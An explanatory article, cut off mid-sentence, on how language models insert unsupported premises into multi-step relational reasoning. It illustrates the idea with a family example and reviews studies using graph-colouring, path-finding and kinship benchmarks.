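# Invented premises in multi-step relational reasoning by language models

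## What an invented premise is, with a family example

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text of its own. People use these models to answer questions about documents, and some questions require combining facts from several sentences. Models sometimes get these questions wrong by adding a fact that the document does not contain and reasoning correctly from it. The context is the text that the model receives and has to answer from. A premise is a statement that a step of reasoning takes as given. An invented premise, also called a hallucinated premise in the literature, is one that the model takes as given although the context neither states nor implies it.

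Suppose a model is given the context "Ruth is Daniel's mother. Daniel is married to Elena. Elena is Tom's mother." and asked what Ruth is to Tom. It writes "Daniel is Tom's father" and answers "grandmother". The last step is valid, because the mother of Tom's father is Tom's grandmother. But the context doesn't identify Tom's father. It implies only that Ruth is the mother of Tom's mother's husband, so she could be Tom's grandmother or his step-grandmother. The model has made a guess that would be right in many real families and written it as a fact.

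If a fourth sentence said "Elena was widowed when Tom was two and met Daniel later," Daniel could not have fathered Tom, because he met Elena after Tom was born. The premise, previously just unsupported, would now contradict the text, and "step-grandmother" would become the better answer.

Researchers often draw facts like these as a graph, with a node for each person and an edge for each relationship:

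```
Ruth --mother of--> Daniel --married to-- Elena --mother of--> Tom
                      |                                         ^
                      +......... father of (invented) ..........+
```

Each stated relationship is a link, and following one link is a hop. The text connects Ruth to Tom in three hops, and the invented link shortens the route to two. *When Do Hallucinations Arise?* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the same kind of shortcut, in which the context links John to Kim and Kim to Scott, but the model goes straight from John to Scott.

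Composition combines links into a new relation. For example, "mother of" followed by "father of" gives "grandmother of". *Symbolic Thought* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a tool for charting the relationships between characters in a story, gives the general pattern as r₁(x, y) and r₂(y, z) together implying r₃(x, z). It also lists two simpler patterns, symmetry and inversion. By symmetry, if Daniel is married to Elena, then Elena is married to Daniel. By inversion, if Ruth is Daniel's mother, then Daniel is her child. A model that writes "Daniel is Ruth's child" has therefore not invented a premise, because the context implies it.

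Combining two family relationships to infer a third requires a rule, and some rules are safer than others. *CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of short stories about made-up families, gives an easy case: if Alice is Bob's mother and Jim is Alice's father, then Jim is Bob's grandfather. Combining "married to" with "mother of" gives no equally safe conclusion, although some benchmark rules allow the inference that a mother's spouse is also her child's parent, as the section on tests of family relationships explains.

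### Conflict with the text and conflict with the world

Hallucination is fluent output that is false or unsupported, and surveys usually divide it into two kinds. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) separates factuality hallucinations, which conflict with knowledge about the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which conflict with the instructions, examples or earlier text the model was working from. An invented premise is a faithfulness hallucination. Tom and Elena do not exist, so a claim about who Tom's father is can be checked only against the context. Context faithfulness is the degree to which an answer rests on what the context states or implies.

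When a question is about real people or companies, an answer can be factually correct and still depart from the text. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a context in which Google was founded in 2001. A model that answers "1998" gives the true date but not the one in the text.

There is an older division, between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations, which *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) took as the starting point for its own split into factuality and faithfulness. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. An extrinsic one, in the wording that *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) repeats, "can neither be supported nor refuted by the input context". The older pair suits the family example rather well. With three sentences in the context, "Daniel is Tom's father" is extrinsic, and the fourth sentence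 turns it into an intrinsic hallucination. (The vocabulary is not stable, though. *The Map of Misbelief* uses "extrinsic" for output that lacks a basis in the model's training data.)

A contradiction is usually easier to catch than an addition. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a program can sometimes find a contradiction by comparing the output with the source, whereas refuting an addition that contradicts nothing often requires outside knowledge. There is no outside knowledge about Tom's family to consult. Such additions are often harmless in ordinary conversation, but according to the same paper, any ungrounded content counts as hallucinated when the output must stay strictly within the input, as in translation or faithful summary. A question about what follows from three sentences is surely a task of that sort.

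In all these cases, the model supplies the unsupported statement. The person asking can also supply a false premise, but that is a different problem, covered in the section on tests of faithfulness.

### How a model comes to write the premise down

Language models generate text by next-token prediction. Given some text, the model computes how probable each possible token (a word or piece of a word) is as the next one, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers train the model on a huge body of writing, adjusting it to make the tokens that really came next more probable. Shorter rounds of training on sample answers and human ratings usually follow. Nothing in the procedure itself restricts the model to facts from the context. After a passage about Daniel, his wife and her son Tom, "Daniel is Tom's father" may be a likely sentence even if the passage doesn't say so.

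A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The model generates this reasoning one token at a time, predicting each token from the text before it. Once the model has written "Daniel is Tom's father", it predicts its answer from that sentence as well as the three original ones.

Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Developers usually train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a problem and receives a reward for success. Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, trace the approach to OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini of 2024 and describe a reward for verifiably correct answers. The resulting models are much better at mathematics and programming than their predecessors. But if the reward depends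 only on the answer, and the correct answer to the family puzzle is "grandmother", a model that gets there by inventing Tom's father receives the same reward as one that derives the relationship from the given premises.

The chain of thought is also where researchers look for invented premises, but it is imperfect evidence. Some developers do not show it to users, and even a visible chain of thought may not describe the computation that produced the answer. Confusingly, researchers also use "faithfulness" to mean that the chain of thought does describe that computation, as Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) note in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, their survey of how researchers grade reasoning.

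### Valid steps, unsound arguments

Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. For questions about a text, a premise counts as true only if the context states or implies it. The model argues that Ruth is Tom's grandmother because Daniel is Tom's father and Ruth is Daniel's mother. This argument is valid but unsound by this standard.

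Lee and Hockenmaier draw nearly the same distinction, between what they call groundedness and validity. Their example is a reasoning step that gives 1965 as the year Einstein died. If the question mentions that he died in 1955, the step is ungrounded. If the earlier steps instead state that he was born in 1879 and died at 76, the step is invalid, because 1879 plus 76 is 1955. A reader therefore needs to know what came before the step to tell which error it contains.

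The two properties vary independently, so there are four combinations. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, sort chains of thought this way. Filled in with the family example, their grid looks like this:

| | The conclusion follows | The conclusion does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| All premises hold | Ruth is Daniel's mother and Daniel is married to Elena, so Ruth is Elena's mother-in-law. | Ruth is Daniel's mother and Daniel is married to Elena, so Ruth is Elena's sister-in-law. |
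| At least one premise fails | Ruth is Daniel's mother and Daniel is Tom's father, so Ruth is Tom's grandmother. | Ruth is Daniel's mother and Daniel is Tom's father, so Ruth is Tom's aunt. |

Cox and colleagues call the "grandmother" pattern confabulation. They induced it in five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families by altering the models' internal activity to steer them towards a wrong answer. In one case, the altered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and drew the conclusion that this would support. The experiment is good evidence that the pattern exists, but it doesn't measure how often unaltered models do this.

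Some papers use "sound" more loosely than logicians do. In *Reason Popper-ly*, Chen and Ma (2026) call an inferred step sound if it follows from the premises it cites, which is closer to validity, and they acknowledge that a chain of such steps may still start from misread premises. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) divides a chain into base claims, which come with the problem and are assumed true, and derived claims, which the model adds. A chain is "hard-sound" if each derived claim is entailed by the claims before it. "Daniel is Tom's father" fails this test, but the step to "grandmother" passes because the invented sentence is now one of the claims before it. A checker would therefore flag only the invented sentence, or nothing at all if it misclassified that sentence as a base claim.

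### Five ways to get a relationship wrong

An invented link is only one of the errors that can spoil a chain of relationships. With the same family, the main ones look like this:

- A link added: the model writes "Daniel is Tom's father", which appears nowhere in the context.
- A link misread: "Daniel is married to Elena" becomes "Daniel is Elena's brother".
- A link reversed in direction: "Ruth is Daniel's mother" becomes "Daniel is Ruth's father".
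- A link overlooked: the model passes over the marriage and answers that Ruth and Tom have no connection.
- A wrong composition of correct links: from Ruth being Daniel's mother and Daniel being Elena's husband, the model concludes that Ruth is Elena's sister-in-law.

Adding, misreading or reversing a link puts a false or unsupported premise into the chain. Overlooking a link leaves out a premise the chain needs. A wrong composition draws a wrong conclusion from good premises, and later steps may then build on that conclusion. A propagation error is a wrong result that correct steps reach from an earlier wrong result.

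Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct often confused the direction of a relationship. For example, a character named Scott was described as both the child and the father of the same man. The models also tended to miss in-law relationships that a reader has to infer.

*The Concrete-Arbitrary Gap* (Pashby, 2026) includes an example of wrong composition. Adam and Kevin are married, Iris is Kevin's parent, and Adam is male. The two-hop question is what Adam is to Iris. All four models that Pashby tested answered "son-in-law" when the facts were in ordinary English. Pashby then replaced "married" and "parent" with nonsense words and gave their definitions. Gemma 4 26B answered "brother-in-law", a wrong composition. Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.8-Max answered "husband", which is what Adam is to Kevin. They may have overlooked the link to Iris or lost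 track of whom the question was about, but it is impossible to tell from their one-word answers. Pashby warns against inferring a typical pattern from a single case.

Some errors also fit more than one category. If a model writes "Daniel is married to Tom's mother, so he is Tom's father", either "added link" or "wrong composition" seems a defensible label, and the choice affects the counts that researchers report. Chen and Ma checked the reasoning of five models on CLUTRR stories of two to ten hops and classed only 0–2% of the detected errors as hallucinated premises. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, about three quarters of the errors were failures to reverse a relationship before combining it with the next. But their checker assigns causes only to steps that break a composition rule. An invented link followed by a correct composition breaks no rule, so it would not be counted. The low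 figure is therefore weak evidence that models seldom invent premises.

Rahmanian, Khomh and colleagues (2026) used a stricter definition and got different results in *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation*, a study of models that turn written requirements into diagrams of a software system's parts and their relationships. They required an explicit passage in the requirements to support every element the model committed to. They also separated "unsupported relations" from "missed requirements", much as *HAD* (2025), a more general classification, separates contradicting the input from leaving information out. In one case, the text says that a project uses requirements and produces a system, and the model adds that the project owns both and specifies how many of each there are. Unsupported relations made up 20.2% of the hallucinations they found in DeepSeek-V4-Pro,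 against 5.5% in the older DeepSeek-R1. For the newer model, that is about one per chain of thought, but the sample was only 20 chains, and some filling-in of detail is hard to avoid in this task.

Overlooked links are harder to count than added ones because an omission leaves no sentence to find. For this reason, Heyman and Zylberberg searched for added links in puzzles about graphs and friendships but not for overlooked ones. They also checked whether the wrong answers that contained an added link would have been correct if the link had existed. The answer "grandmother" for Ruth and Tom passes this check.

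## How often reasoning models add links: graph and friendship puzzles

Heyman and Zylberberg looked for added links in graph colouring, a puzzle in which the solver gives each vertex (node) of a graph one of a fixed number of colours. Two vertices that share an edge must have different colours. A computer program can always determine the correct answer by finding a valid colouring or proving that none exists. The prompt lists every edge, so an edge that isn't on the list doesn't exist. In the family example, by contrast, the context didn't specify who Tom's father was.

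One extra edge can make a solvable puzzle impossible. Suppose five people are going to a party, each in a red, green, blue or yellow shirt, and nobody wants to match a friend. Every pair are friends except George and Heather, so those two can both wear red while the other three take the remaining colours. If a model invents a friendship between George and Heather, it can correctly conclude from that false premise that the puzzle is impossible, because all five people would need different colours and there are only four.

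An edge can only rule colourings out. A model that invents edges will therefore tend to label solvable puzzles impossible, while one that overlooks edges will tend to produce colourings in which two neighbours have the same colour. So the final answers give some evidence of whether a model added or missed links, even when the developer hides the chain of thought.

### The eight-vertex experiment

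The main set had 500 puzzles, each a random graph with eight vertices to be coloured with four colours. Each graph had between 14 and 23 of the 28 possible edges. Of the 500 puzzles, 306 had a solution and 194 did not. Each puzzle came in two wordings. The mathematical wording numbered the vertices 0 to 7 and listed the edges as pairs, such as (0, 3). The other described friendships among Alice, Bob, Carol, Dave, Ethan, Fran, George and Heather, who were choosing shirts for a party. Every model received every puzzle five times in each wording, for 5,000 runs per model.

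Heyman and Zylberberg tested six reasoning models from 2024 and 2025: OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview and xAI's Grok 3 Mini Beta. For o3-mini and Grok, they also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

Error rates differed enormously. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got more than 10% of the solvable puzzles wrong in the mathematical wording and more than 20% in the friendship wording. At high effort, o3-mini and Grok 3 Mini made no mistakes at all in the mathematical wording, and only two and five mistakes respectively in 2,500 friendship runs. But the mistakes were mostly of one type. Almost every model erred mainly by calling solvable puzzles impossible, which is what one would expect from invented edges. (The exception was Grok at high effort,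 with its five mistakes.)

Another possible explanation is that the models search badly and give up without finding a colouring that exists, but the evidence counts against this as the main cause. Heyman and Zylberberg favoured an explanation of this kind in earlier work, because o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did worse on graphs that are hard to colour one vertex at a time without backtracking. But that comparison mixed graphs with different numbers of edges, and the models also make more mistakes when there are more edges. When they compared graphs with equal numbers of edges, both models did better on the graphs that were harder to colour in this way. Heyman and Zylberberg can't explain the reversal.

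They then turned to the text of the responses. They wrote programs that searched for claims that a particular edge exists, and reviewed the apparent inventions by hand. Their check of whether each false "impossible" would have been right if the invented edges had existed gave very different results for different models:

| Model and wording | False "impossible" answers | Right if the invented edges existed | Share of the false answers | Share of all runs on solvable puzzles |
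|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, mathematics | 39 | 33 | 85% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, friendships | 16 | 15 | 94% | 1.0% |
| Grok 3 Mini Beta at low effort, mathematics | 143 | 17 | 12% | 1.1% |

The last column divides by 1,530, the number of runs on solvable puzzles in one wording. By this measure, invented edges that would explain a wrong answer were about as common in Grok's runs as in Gemini's. Grok's share was only 12% because it made many more mistakes of other kinds. In all three rows, such inventions appeared in one or two of every hundred runs on solvable puzzles.

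An edge invented at random would usually fail this check, because most of the solvable puzzles with fewer edges have no single edge whose addition would make them impossible. Passing is therefore evidence that the invented edge caused the answer, but it isn't proof. A model could arrive at "impossible" in some other way and then invent an edge to justify it, much as Cox and colleagues' altered models invented facts to support the answers they had been steered towards.

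Many responses contained an invented edge but did not wrongly answer "impossible". Some of these puzzles were impossible anyway, and others stayed solvable with the extra edge. In many cases, the model corrected its mistake before answering. Heyman and Zylberberg observed these corrections informally and did not count them.

### Why George and Heather?

No vertex was special in the random graphs, so every possible edge was missing about equally often. But the models invented some edges more often than others in every combination of model and wording for which there were data. In the mathematical wording, they generally invented (6, 7) most often, and (5, 6) was also common, with (5, 7) somewhat less so. In the friendship wording, they most often invented a friendship between George and Heather, followed by Fran and George, then Fran and Heather. Fran, George and Heather correspond to vertices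 5, 6 and 7.

This bias made possible a further test that needs only the final answers. Heyman and Zylberberg generated 400 solvable graphs with 20 to 23 edges and confirmed that each had at least one missing edge that would make the puzzle impossible if added. They generated an "adversarial" set of another 400 in the same way, but also required that (6, 7) be absent and that adding it would make the puzzle impossible. If models tend to invent (6, 7) and inventions cause wrong answers, error rates should be highest on the adversarial set.

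For almost all models, in both wordings, errors rose from the original solvable puzzles to the ones with many edges, and rose again on the adversarial puzzles. The pattern was less clear only where a model made few mistakes. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and for Grok at low effort, the share of false "impossible" answers that an invented edge would explain also rose greatly. Most of their mistakes on the original puzzles seem to have had another cause, but invented edges became the main cause on puzzles more likely to prompt them.

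This is the best evidence in the study that invented edges cause errors, but there is another possible explanation. If adding (6, 7) would make a puzzle impossible, vertices 6 and 7 must have the same colour in every solution. A model that colours the vertices in numerical order might make more errors on such puzzles even if it invents no edges. A matching set of puzzles built around (0, 1) would have helped to rule this out.

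The cause of the bias is unknown. Heyman and Zylberberg rule out the possibility that the list of edges fell outside the model's context window, because the prompts and responses were too short for that. They conjecture that the models do not reliably distinguish what the prompt states from their own writing in the chain of thought. If so, developers might reduce the bias by giving prompt tokens and chain-of-thought tokens different internal markers. Their other conjecture is that models represent numbers or orderings poorly, so they confuse items late in a sequence more easily than early ones.

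Confusion between the prompt and the chain of thought could explain why an invented edge persists once the model has written it down, but it is less obvious how it would produce the edge in the first place or why it would favour (6, 7). A weakness with late items fits the bias better. However, the sample prompts list the edges in order, so (6, 7) is the last entry whenever it is real. The models may be making errors with high numbers or with the end of the list, and shuffling the list would separate these possibilities. The study looked only at the models' text, so it provides no internal evidence for either conjecture. The section on how a model keeps track of who is related to whom covers research on the internal mechanism.

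### Smaller and larger graphs

Models invent edges mainly in larger puzzles. In two-colouring problems on the 63 possible graphs with four vertices and at least one edge, no model's error rate exceeded about 2%, and Claude, Gemini and Grok made no mistakes.

The eight-vertex puzzles were too easy to reveal much about o3-mini and Grok at high effort, so Heyman and Zylberberg gave these two models 500 graphs with 12 vertices and six colours, half of them solvable. Overall error rates were much higher than on eight vertices, though still no more than a few per cent, and most errors were again false "impossible" answers. Most of these answers would have been right if an edge the model invented had been in the graph, except for Grok in the mathematical wording, where this was true of 9 out of 24. Grok's visible chain of thought also contained invented edges considerably more often than on the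 smaller graphs.

In the larger graph, the most commonly invented link was (10, 11), or a friendship between Kathy and Larry in the friendship version. These are the last two vertices, so the bias is toward the end of the sequence rather than the numbers 6 and 7 in particular.

### What the text search could miss

The search programs recognise only certain ways of stating that an edge exists. Manual review removed false alarms, but the programs could miss invented edges stated in unexpected wording, so Heyman and Zylberberg treat their rates as approximate lower bounds.

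Hidden reasoning was a bigger obstacle. OpenAI and Google did not expose the chains of thought of o1-mini, o3-mini and Gemini, so only the explanations given with the answers were available. For o1-mini, and for o3-mini at low and medium effort, these had too little detail to search. For Gemini and for o3-mini at high effort, the search covered only false "impossible" answers. These explanations may also misdescribe the model's reasoning, which is why the adversarial test matters.

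The five runs of each puzzle were not always independent either. Gemini and Grok sometimes gave word-for-word identical responses to a repeated prompt. Grok's two false "impossible" answers at high effort on the eight-vertex friendship puzzles were one such pair. Heyman and Zylberberg counted every copy because they wanted the probability of an error given a prompt, but the small counts therefore include fewer distinct mistakes than they seem to.

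Invalid colourings were rare. This suggests that overlooked edges, which the search left out, were much rarer than invented ones, but the evidence is indirect. A model can catch a missed edge by checking its finished colouring against the list of edges, but it has no colouring to check when it answers "impossible". Some overlooked edges may therefore have been corrected before they affected the answer.

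### Finding a path: the Deep Reasoning Dataset

Overlooked links are easier to see in path-finding puzzles, where a missed edge can cut off the only route. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, built a collection of such puzzles called the Deep Reasoning Dataset. The model receives a list of one-way edges and has to find a path from a start node to a goal node. One of their examples, drawn as a graph, has node 5 as the start and node 6 as the goal:

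```
5 ---> 4 ---> 1
|
+----> 3 ---> 6
       ^
       |
       2
```

Two numbers describe how hard a puzzle is. The number of branches is the number of edges that leave the start node. Here it is two, because a solver at node 5 can go to 4 or 3. Lookahead is the number of steps a solver must explore along all branches at once to know which first move is right. After one step the solver has reached 4 and 3 and can't yet choose between them. After two it has reached 1 and the goal, 6, so the lookahead is two.

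Lookahead is a better measure of difficulty than path length. In a chain, each node leads only to the next, so the first move is obvious however far away the goal is. A chain of any length therefore has a lookahead of one.

The dataset contains 2,220 examples, with lookaheads from 2 to 800 and up to 16 branches, as well as chains of up to 1,536 steps. Rameshkumar and colleagues tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and two ordinary models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. They also tried o3, a larger reasoning model, on a few of the hardest puzzles. On the hard puzzles of an older benchmark, NLGraph, o3-mini scored 99% and DeepSeek-R1 96%, but those puzzles have an average lookahead of less than two. On the new puzzles, every model's accuracy dropped abruptly towards zero as lookahead grew, and it dropped sooner with more branches. The reasoning models stayed accurate at larger lookaheads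 than the ordinary ones.

Rameshkumar and colleagues also counted how often a model's output contained at least one edge that was not in the prompt. The rate exceeded 50% in some settings but was much lower for the reasoning models. On graphs with several branches, the rate was high at small lookaheads, dropped almost to zero at medium ones and rose again at very large ones. During the drop, the models increasingly gave incomplete paths or concluded that no path existed. Such answers name few edges that could be invented, so the lower rate does not mean that the models became more careful. On chains, the rate stayed near zero up to moderate lengths and then climbed steeply.

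### Overlooked and invented links in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning

To find the cause of the errors, Rameshkumar and colleagues read DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought on puzzles with a lookahead of at least 300. They took 20 cases in which the model's answer was that no path existed, although one always did, and 20 in which it returned a wrong path.

| Error in the chain of thought | Model found no path | Model returned a wrong path |
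|---|---|---|
| Overlooked a necessary edge at an intermediate step | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Overlooked a branch at the start node | 5 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Invented an edge | 2 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

A single chain of thought can contain several errors, so the columns add up to more than 20. In one case the model found an edge leaving node 220 and said it was the only one, but there was another. After an oversight like this, DeepSeek-R1 typically followed the wrong branch without further mistakes and reported that the goal could not be reached. This is a propagation error, a pattern discussed in the section on why later steps agree with the invented link.

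The structure of the puzzles explains much of the difference between the two columns. Each graph has exactly one path from start to goal, so if a model gives any other path to the goal, it must include at least one edge that doesn't exist. A model that noticed every edge on the true path would have little reason to say that there was no path. Sorting the cases by wrong answer therefore largely determined which kind of link error the researchers would find. The table contains 20 cases of each wrong answer regardless of how common each one was, so it can't be used to determine whether DeepSeek-R1 overlooks or invents edges more often overall.

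In 11 of the 20 wrong paths, the model made two errors together. It overlooked a real edge at an intermediate step on the correct branch, and it invented an edge to reach the goal by the wrong branch. A search of these responses for invented edges alone would miss the overlooked ones.

The two studies are compatible, although inventions dominate in one and oversights are frequent in the other. An invented edge can make a colouring puzzle seem impossible, and an overlooked edge can do the same to a path puzzle. Path puzzles can also be much larger. One with two branches and a lookahead of 300 has more than 600 nodes, while an eight-vertex graph has at most 23 listed edges. It is easier to miss one entry in a list that long than one friendship among eight people. Family stories are closer in size to the party puzzle.

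The friendship puzzles are closer in form to another part of the dataset, in which Rameshkumar and colleagues turned the same graphs into sentences with made-up adjectives, such as "If someone is cetgu, they are imuack", and asked the models for the next step in a proof. Accuracy collapsed at smaller lookaheads than with numbered edges. For DeepSeek-R1 and o3, the decline began between lookaheads of 10 and 64. Since the models had to supply only the next step, the scores do not measure how many links they invented on the way.

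### Evidence from newer models

No published study appears to replicate either experiment on the leading models of late 2026. The rates above are for models from 2024 and 2025, and nobody seems to have measured how far the rates have fallen since. Several studies from 2026 come close, but each lacks something a replication would need.

Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems*, tested models on graphs of 8 to 160 nodes taken from real networks of roads, flights, web pages and co-authors. They used o3-mini to label the errors in responses with wrong answers, and three postgraduate students reviewed a subset of the labels. For Qwen3-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, misremembering the graph made up more than 21% of the labelled errors in two of the three groups of tasks. The figure reached 42.6% for non-reasoning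 variants. These percentages are shares of errors, not of all responses, and the misremembering label covers both extra and missing edges.

In the same study, Zhang and colleagues kept the graphs at 80 nodes and 200 edges but lengthened the node names, so that the prompt grew from about 4,000 to 64,000 tokens while the puzzle stayed the same. On a task that involves finding triangles of connected nodes, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 100% to 22%. Longer prompts can evidently reduce accuracy even when there are no more links to remember, although this test did not establish whether the model was inventing edges, overlooking them or failing in some other way.

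*Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (Porras-Valenzuela, Arora and Ribeiro, 2026) directly counts invented links. It defines a hallucination as any mention of a node or edge that doesn't exist, which is close to the definition in the two 2025 studies. However, its models are small (about 7 billion parameters) and specially trained for graph problems, so the results are weak evidence about leading general-purpose models.

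The most encouraging figures come from Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks*. They gave models a list of equalities between variables and asked whether two of the variables were equal. For example, if a = b and b = c, then a and c are equal. With 144 variables, error rates across all densities of links peaked at about 1% for GPT-5-mini and for DeepSeek-V3.2 in thinking mode, and at about 3.4% for the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1. Without thinking mode, DeepSeek-V3.2's peak error rate exceeded 90%.

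Zheng and colleagues scored only the yes-or-no answers, so they did not count invented links. A wrong "yes" would suggest an invented link and a wrong "no" would suggest an overlooked one, but the overall error rates combine the two. Their breakdown by distance isolates the wrong "no" answers, because it covers only pairs of variables that a chain of equalities connects. For DeepSeek-R1, the rate of these errors rose from about 0.04% when the shortest chain had three links to 0.78% when it had seven.

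## What tests of family relationships show

The graph puzzles had only one kind of link, an edge between two vertices. Benchmarks (standard sets of questions for comparing models) about families have several kinds, so they test whether a model can combine links into new relationships as well as keep track of them. They also look more like the stories and documents that people ask models about.

Kinship is convenient for this purpose because many relationships can be derived from a few basic ones. Given only who is whose parent, who is married to whom and who is male or female, a program can use exact rules to work out grandmothers, cousins, brothers-in-law and great-uncles. In *Kinship Data Benchmark for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) add that the number of hops in a question is easy to count, and that a program can generate new families that were not in any model's training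 data.

The familiarity of family relationships is also a weakness in these tests, because training data contain a lot of writing about families and a model can often guess a relationship without deriving it. Several of the tests below are designed to make guessing less useful by changing either the rules or the words.

### How the test stories are made

CLUTRR, the benchmark that Sinha and colleagues published in 2019, uses a program to turn small family graphs into prose with templates that crowd-workers wrote. *Differentiable Reasoning over Long Stories* (2022), which used the benchmark, reprints an example in which Dorothy goes for ice cream with her brother Michael, who is Donald's father. The question is what Dorothy is to Donald, and the answer is "aunt". The data file also stores the derivation: Donald's father is Michael, and Michael's sister is Dorothy. Researchers could compare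 a model's steps with this derivation, but they usually compare only the answers.

In the standard set-up, researchers train systems on stories with two or three links and test them on stories with up to ten. Some versions add facts, which may give a second route to the answer, describe relatives who are not on the route, or describe people unconnected to the question.

Language models still score surprisingly low on CLUTRR. Mohsenvand's *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) cites 57.6% to 61.9% for GPT-4o and 73.2% for the best frontier reasoning model. Mohsenvand also built a small specialised network for combining relations. Given the family graphs directly, it solved every story of five to ten links and missed only nine shorter ones. It solved 64.6% when a 7-billion-parameter language model had to read the prose for it. For this system at least, the hard part was extracting the relationships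 from the text.

Low scores on the original CLUTRR stories are poor evidence of bad reasoning, because some of the errors come from the stories themselves. In *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning*, Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023) used GPT-3 to translate CLUTRR stories into facts for a logic program. On stories without extra facts, this system scored 68.5% in the original release and 97% on 100 stories that they generated with corrected code. They attribute the difference to errors in the templates and to family graphs that violate common sense.

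*PhantomWiki* (2025) generates a fictional world on demand. The program builds family trees, assigns friendships at random, and gives everyone a name, date of birth, job and hobby. It then writes an encyclopedia-style article about each person, and the model being tested receives only these articles. Much of the difficulty is in finding the right articles among many.

*PhantomEnvironments* (2026) uses the same generator to train models that search for information, in a world of 1,000 people and 100 family trees. A query in Prolog, a logic programming language, supplies the correct answers. A question can have several correct answers, since a person may have more than one sister.

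### Kinship systems with unfamiliar rules

Sun and Kazakov's benchmark, KinshipQA, is built on the fact that societies classify relatives differently. In English, the sister of either parent is an "aunt". In the Hawaiian system, a mother's sister is also a "mother". The Omaha system puts some relatives in a different generation, so a mother's brother's son, who would be a cousin in English, counts as a mother's brother. The Crow system does something similar on the father's side, where a father's sister's son counts as a father.

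The benchmark has 3,134 questions on seven systems. For each system, a program started with four founders and simulated 50 years of marriages and births under that system's rules about who may marry whom, producing a population of 60 to 70 people. A database query found the correct answer to each question. Another program wrote the relevant facts as simple sentences such as "Alice is the mother of Bob".

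Two of the systems, Eskimo (the anthropological name for the type that English follows) and Sudanese, have no rules that override biological descriptions. The other five do. Sun and Kazakov tested six models, instructing them to give only the answer, without an explanation. The percentages below are exact matches with the correct answer:

| Model | Directly stated facts | Biological chains of 2–4 hops | Classification by the five overriding systems |
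|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100.0 | 92.6 | 62.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100.0 | 88.7 | 47.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100.0 | 99.5 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.7 | 98.1 | 61.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100.0 | 98.4 | 64.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 91.4 | 93.9 | 51.0 |

Every model did far worse on the classification questions than on the biological chains. The smallest drop was 30 percentage points, for GPT-4o-mini. (The paper's own "average" row covers only the last three models, whose weights are public. So does its headline result, a fall from 96.0% on the Eskimo and Sudanese systems to 81.8% on the other five.)

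The same three models scored lowest on the classification questions for Omaha, at 44.1%, followed by Crow at 55.2%. They reached 71.6% on the Dravidian system, which distinguishes two kinds of cousin. For Omaha, Sun and Kazakov also report 51.9% on questions where the system's rule conflicts with the biological description and 91.7% where the two agree. Both figures are higher than the 44.1%, which is impossible if all three describe the same models and questions, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. In all five systems, though, scores were lower when the rule and the description conflicted.

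A typical Omaha error is to call the mother's brother's son a "cousin". The model combines the correct links using the English rule, so this is a wrong composition with no invented link. Sun and Kazakov interpret such errors as a failure to apply rules that the models can state. However, the contexts in their printed examples give only the family facts, so the model must recall the system's rules from training. A model that never learned the Omaha rule would make the same mistake.

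Longer chains were not always harder. In the systems with overriding rules, accuracy rose from 68.5% on three-hop questions to 86.1% on four-hop ones, because most of the four-hop questions were about biological chains. In the other two systems, it fell from 97.6% to 86.7%. Some errors came from length alone. For example, when asked for the grandchildren of Lisa's paternal uncle, the model listed his three children, stopping one hop short.

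The near-perfect scores on biological chains in KinshipQA also come from contexts that contain only the facts needed for the answer, so a model never has to choose between relevant and irrelevant relatives. A real family history mentions many people at once, which gives a model many more chances to connect the wrong two. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and Sun and Kazakov chose mid-tier versions of the commercial ones to save money.

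### Ordinary words and nonsense words

Pashby presented each of 500 family graphs in two versions, keeping the English kinship system in both but changing the words in one. In the English version, for example, Julia and Ben are siblings and Ben is a parent of Eric. The other version defines "wug" as the sibling relation and "nuk" as the parent relation, then lists the same facts as wug(Julia, Ben) and nuk(Ben, Eric). In both versions, Pashby gave everyone's gender and asked in English what Julia is to Eric. The answer to both is "aunt".

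The four models, all from 2026, first answered without visible reasoning. Pashby also ran them with a reasoning budget, a limit on the number of tokens they could spend on a chain of thought before answering. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

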